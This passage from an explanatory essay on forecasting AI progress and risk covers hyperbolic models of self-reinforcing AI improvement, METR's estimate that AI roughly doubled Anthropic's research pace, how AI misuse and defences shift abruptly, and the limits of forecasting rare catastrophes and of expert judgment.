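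Changing inputs are a manageable problem for forecasts of about a year. Companies order chips and start building data centres well in advance, so a forecaster can often see slower growth in computing power coming before it affects new models. Simply extrapolating a curve ignores that information.

### Growth that feeds on itself

A virus does not become more contagious because more people have it. AI systems, however, can help develop better AI systems, so a higher level of capability can raise the growth rate. A simple equation for this is

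$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+\varepsilon},$$

where *A* is capability. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the proportional growth rate, $kA^{\varepsilon}$, rises with capability. Dividing both sides by $A^{1+\varepsilon}$ and integrating from a starting value $A_0$ gives

$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{-\varepsilon} - \varepsilon k t\right)^{-1/\varepsilon}.$$

The expression in brackets falls steadily and reaches zero at

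$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon k A_0^{\varepsilon}}.$$

However small ε is, each doubling of *A* takes only $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and *A* goes to infinity. This is called hyperbolic growth. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

| ε | Length of second doubling | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
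|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a feedback strength ε of 0.1, the second doubling takes only 7% less time than the first. That difference would be too small to detect at first, since METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 18% below its estimate to 23% above. An exponential would still forecast the next doubling or two quite well, but ten doublings would take about a quarter less time than it forecast.

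No real process can follow the hyperbola all the way to infinity, and Ord's paper explains why it would probably leave the curve well before reaching a ceiling. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. People or AI systems design a new model, train it and use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many cycles fit into that time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If it has any lower limit above zero, capability stays finite at every date, however large each step is.

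Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of computers. Faster computers make the researchers faster, so if the first doubling takes 24 months, the next takes 12, then 6, and speed becomes infinite after 48 months. But if no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long, speed doubles after 24, 36, 42 and 45 months, and every 3 months from then on. At month 48 the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed is growing exponentially, sixteenfold a year, instead of becoming infinite.

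Ord thinks a similar sequence is plausible for AI. Growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as automation shortened the generation time, settle into a faster exponential, and then level off near a ceiling. A hyperbola might describe the second stage well. Work that AI cannot speed up would also limit the acceleration. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call such bottlenecks "weak links" and argue that they limit explosive growth.

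Rising growth rates alone do not show that a quantity will become infinite by some date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth would become infinite, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels it has not yet reached.

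Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time between failures, a common measure of reliability in engineering. The time horizon can go to infinity when the success rate reaches 100%. A system with an infinite time horizon would do tasks like METR's with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR has tried to measure the feedback at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff examined the company's internal data, and they published their results on 5 November. Infobae reports that they concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

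The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7.

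METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

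Outsiders can check little of this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

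Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because people answered quickly and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

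The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. In Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and how much AI contributed is still unclear. Naam adds that Anthropic's public record shows a company catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. *Iron Makes Iron* describes similar doubts among staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

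METR's finding about training compute does not refute this explanation, because companies also spend money on experiments, staff and data. The two explanations can also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on research tasks, one analyst can count the cost as higher spending and another can count the work as help from AI. Both would be right about the past, but their forecasts would differ. Growth driven mainly by spending should slow when budgets or chip supplies stop keeping up, but growth could continue or speed up even with flat budgets if better models make each dollar of research more productive.

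The acceleration is probably real, since even the bottom of the confidence interval for the index is 1.5. AI probably contributed to it, but the 80% figure rests mostly on METR's judgment of evidence that others cannot see. The finding counts against the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which capability growth speeds up only if growth in computing power does. Their model could still be right if Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew much faster than before.

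Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A single change of pace cannot show whether the acceleration will compound. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in that conclusion.

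### Misusers who choose and defenders who adapt

In an epidemic model, new infections come from existing ones, so the number of cases today largely determines the number next week. Misuse spreads this way to some extent, because criminals copy one another and share tools. But a new AI model or hacking tool can reach thousands of people on the day of its release, without contact with earlier users. In the Bass model, this would be like a sudden jump in the innovation coefficient, which the model treats as constant.

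Criminals also choose whether an attack is worth its cost. Imagine a type of attack that takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, succeeds once in 100 attempts and brings in $50,000 when it does. The average return is $500, so nobody attempts it. If AI tools cut the cost by 5% a month, the attack becomes profitable after 13 and a half months, and everyone facing those figures has a reason to start at about the same time. If banks then halve the success rate, the return falls to $250 and the attack is unprofitable for another 13 and a half months. The cost falls smoothly throughout, but the number of attacks goes from zero to many and back to zero. Real criminals have different costs and skills, so the changes would be less abrupt.

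Attack counts from before the jump would show no sign of it, and later counts would look like explosive growth until the banks responded. Criminals may also switch targets instead of giving up, so that one series falls as another rises.

Companies can sometimes reverse an increase in misuse quickly, as OpenAI apparently did with jailbreak prompts, because they can change the safeguards on their own servers. They cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, so a jump in misuse that follows the release of a downloadable model may be harder to reverse.

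A growth curve can still give reasonable short-term forecasts of misuse while tools, safeguards and defences stay the same, but nobody knows how long that will be. In Japan, extending the summer's trend in data breach reports by a few weeks would have produced a forecast of about 12 reports a day for early October 2026, less than a quarter of the actual number.

Forecasters can do better by watching for the events that cause these jumps, such as the release of a capable open model, a published way around a safeguard, or a change in a platform's rules. They can then make separate forecasts with and without each event.

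### Catastrophes with no early series

Methods for forecasting from early data need some past events to work with, but a rare catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, might be the first of its kind. The forecaster then has a record with no events, which rules out very little. Suppose four years of widespread AI use pass without a catastrophe, and that catastrophes would occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none is $e^{-4\lambda}$, which stays above 5% for any λ up to about 0.75. The record is compatible with both a rate of zero and a 53% chance of a catastrophe in the next year. If new models keep raising the danger, the four years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence about the fifth.

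One alternative is to extrapolate from small incidents to large ones. In many kinds of disaster, the share of events above a given size falls as a power of that size. If the power is α, the share of events at least 10,000 times as large as the smallest ones in the record is

$$10{,}000^{-\alpha} = 10^{-4\alpha}.$$

With 100 recorded events, a forecaster might estimate α as 1, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 1.2. The share of events in the extreme category is then between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 63,000. Even a fairly precise estimate for small events therefore leaves a 40-fold uncertainty about how often the largest ones occur.

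This calculation also assumes that small and large events have the same causes. A thousand voice-cloning scams provide almost no evidence about the risk of an engineered pandemic, because deceiving a bank and making a pathogen in a laboratory have different requirements. Failed attempts at the same kind of attack would be much better evidence, but people who plan such attacks have strong reasons to hide their failures.

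A simple model's accuracy over short ranges does little to justify using it here. Someone who forecasts every month that no catastrophe will happen may be right for years, but their forecasts give no warning before a catastrophe happens.

### What forecasters use instead of curves

When extrapolating a curve is not enough, forecasters can model the causes of growth, as Whitfill and colleagues did for computing power. These models can include changes that have not yet affected the results, such as a planned spending cut. They can also be wrong about the causes, which probably helps explain why the CDC's four-month Ebola forecast failed. For AI, such models have so far mostly been checked against past data. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the cycle his model depends on is getting shorter.

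Causal models of catastrophes usually multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as getting a capable AI model, obtaining materials and avoiding detection, so errors in those probabilities multiply too. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent and 243 if they all point the same way. Tests and experiments can improve the estimate for a single step, but they cannot check the combined probability.

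Threshold tests are simpler than predicting a date. A company names a level of capability in advance and says what it will do when a model reaches it. Anthropic has such a threshold for AI research. According to Cotra, it requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. Before that point, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely.

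The threshold is clearly defined but hard to apply. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached it. According to KSL, METR later found that the public version of that report had understated the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The estimate is about 2, but the plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show who is right. A threshold test needs much more precise measurements or a rule for handling unclear results.

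In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Outside reviews like these are the best check on threshold tests so far, and both found that the company's case was weaker than it had seemed.

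When forecasters have neither a data series nor a good model, the remaining option is structured expert judgment. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They defined tripling as any two-year period with as much growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

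The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups what probability they would give if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median moved to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would become that capable. The result is useful even if both groups turn out to be wrong, because it identifies a measurement that would bring their forecasts closer together. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed few forecasts, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

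The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet. METR found a doubling of pace at Anthropic, which is below the study's threefold mark and comes from one company and a different measure. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the groups were small and unrepresentative and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Expert forecasts are easier to check when they predict a measured quantity a few months ahead, like Cotra's forecast of time horizons for the end of 2026. For unprecedented disasters, there may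 never be enough outcomes to show which group of forecasters to trust.
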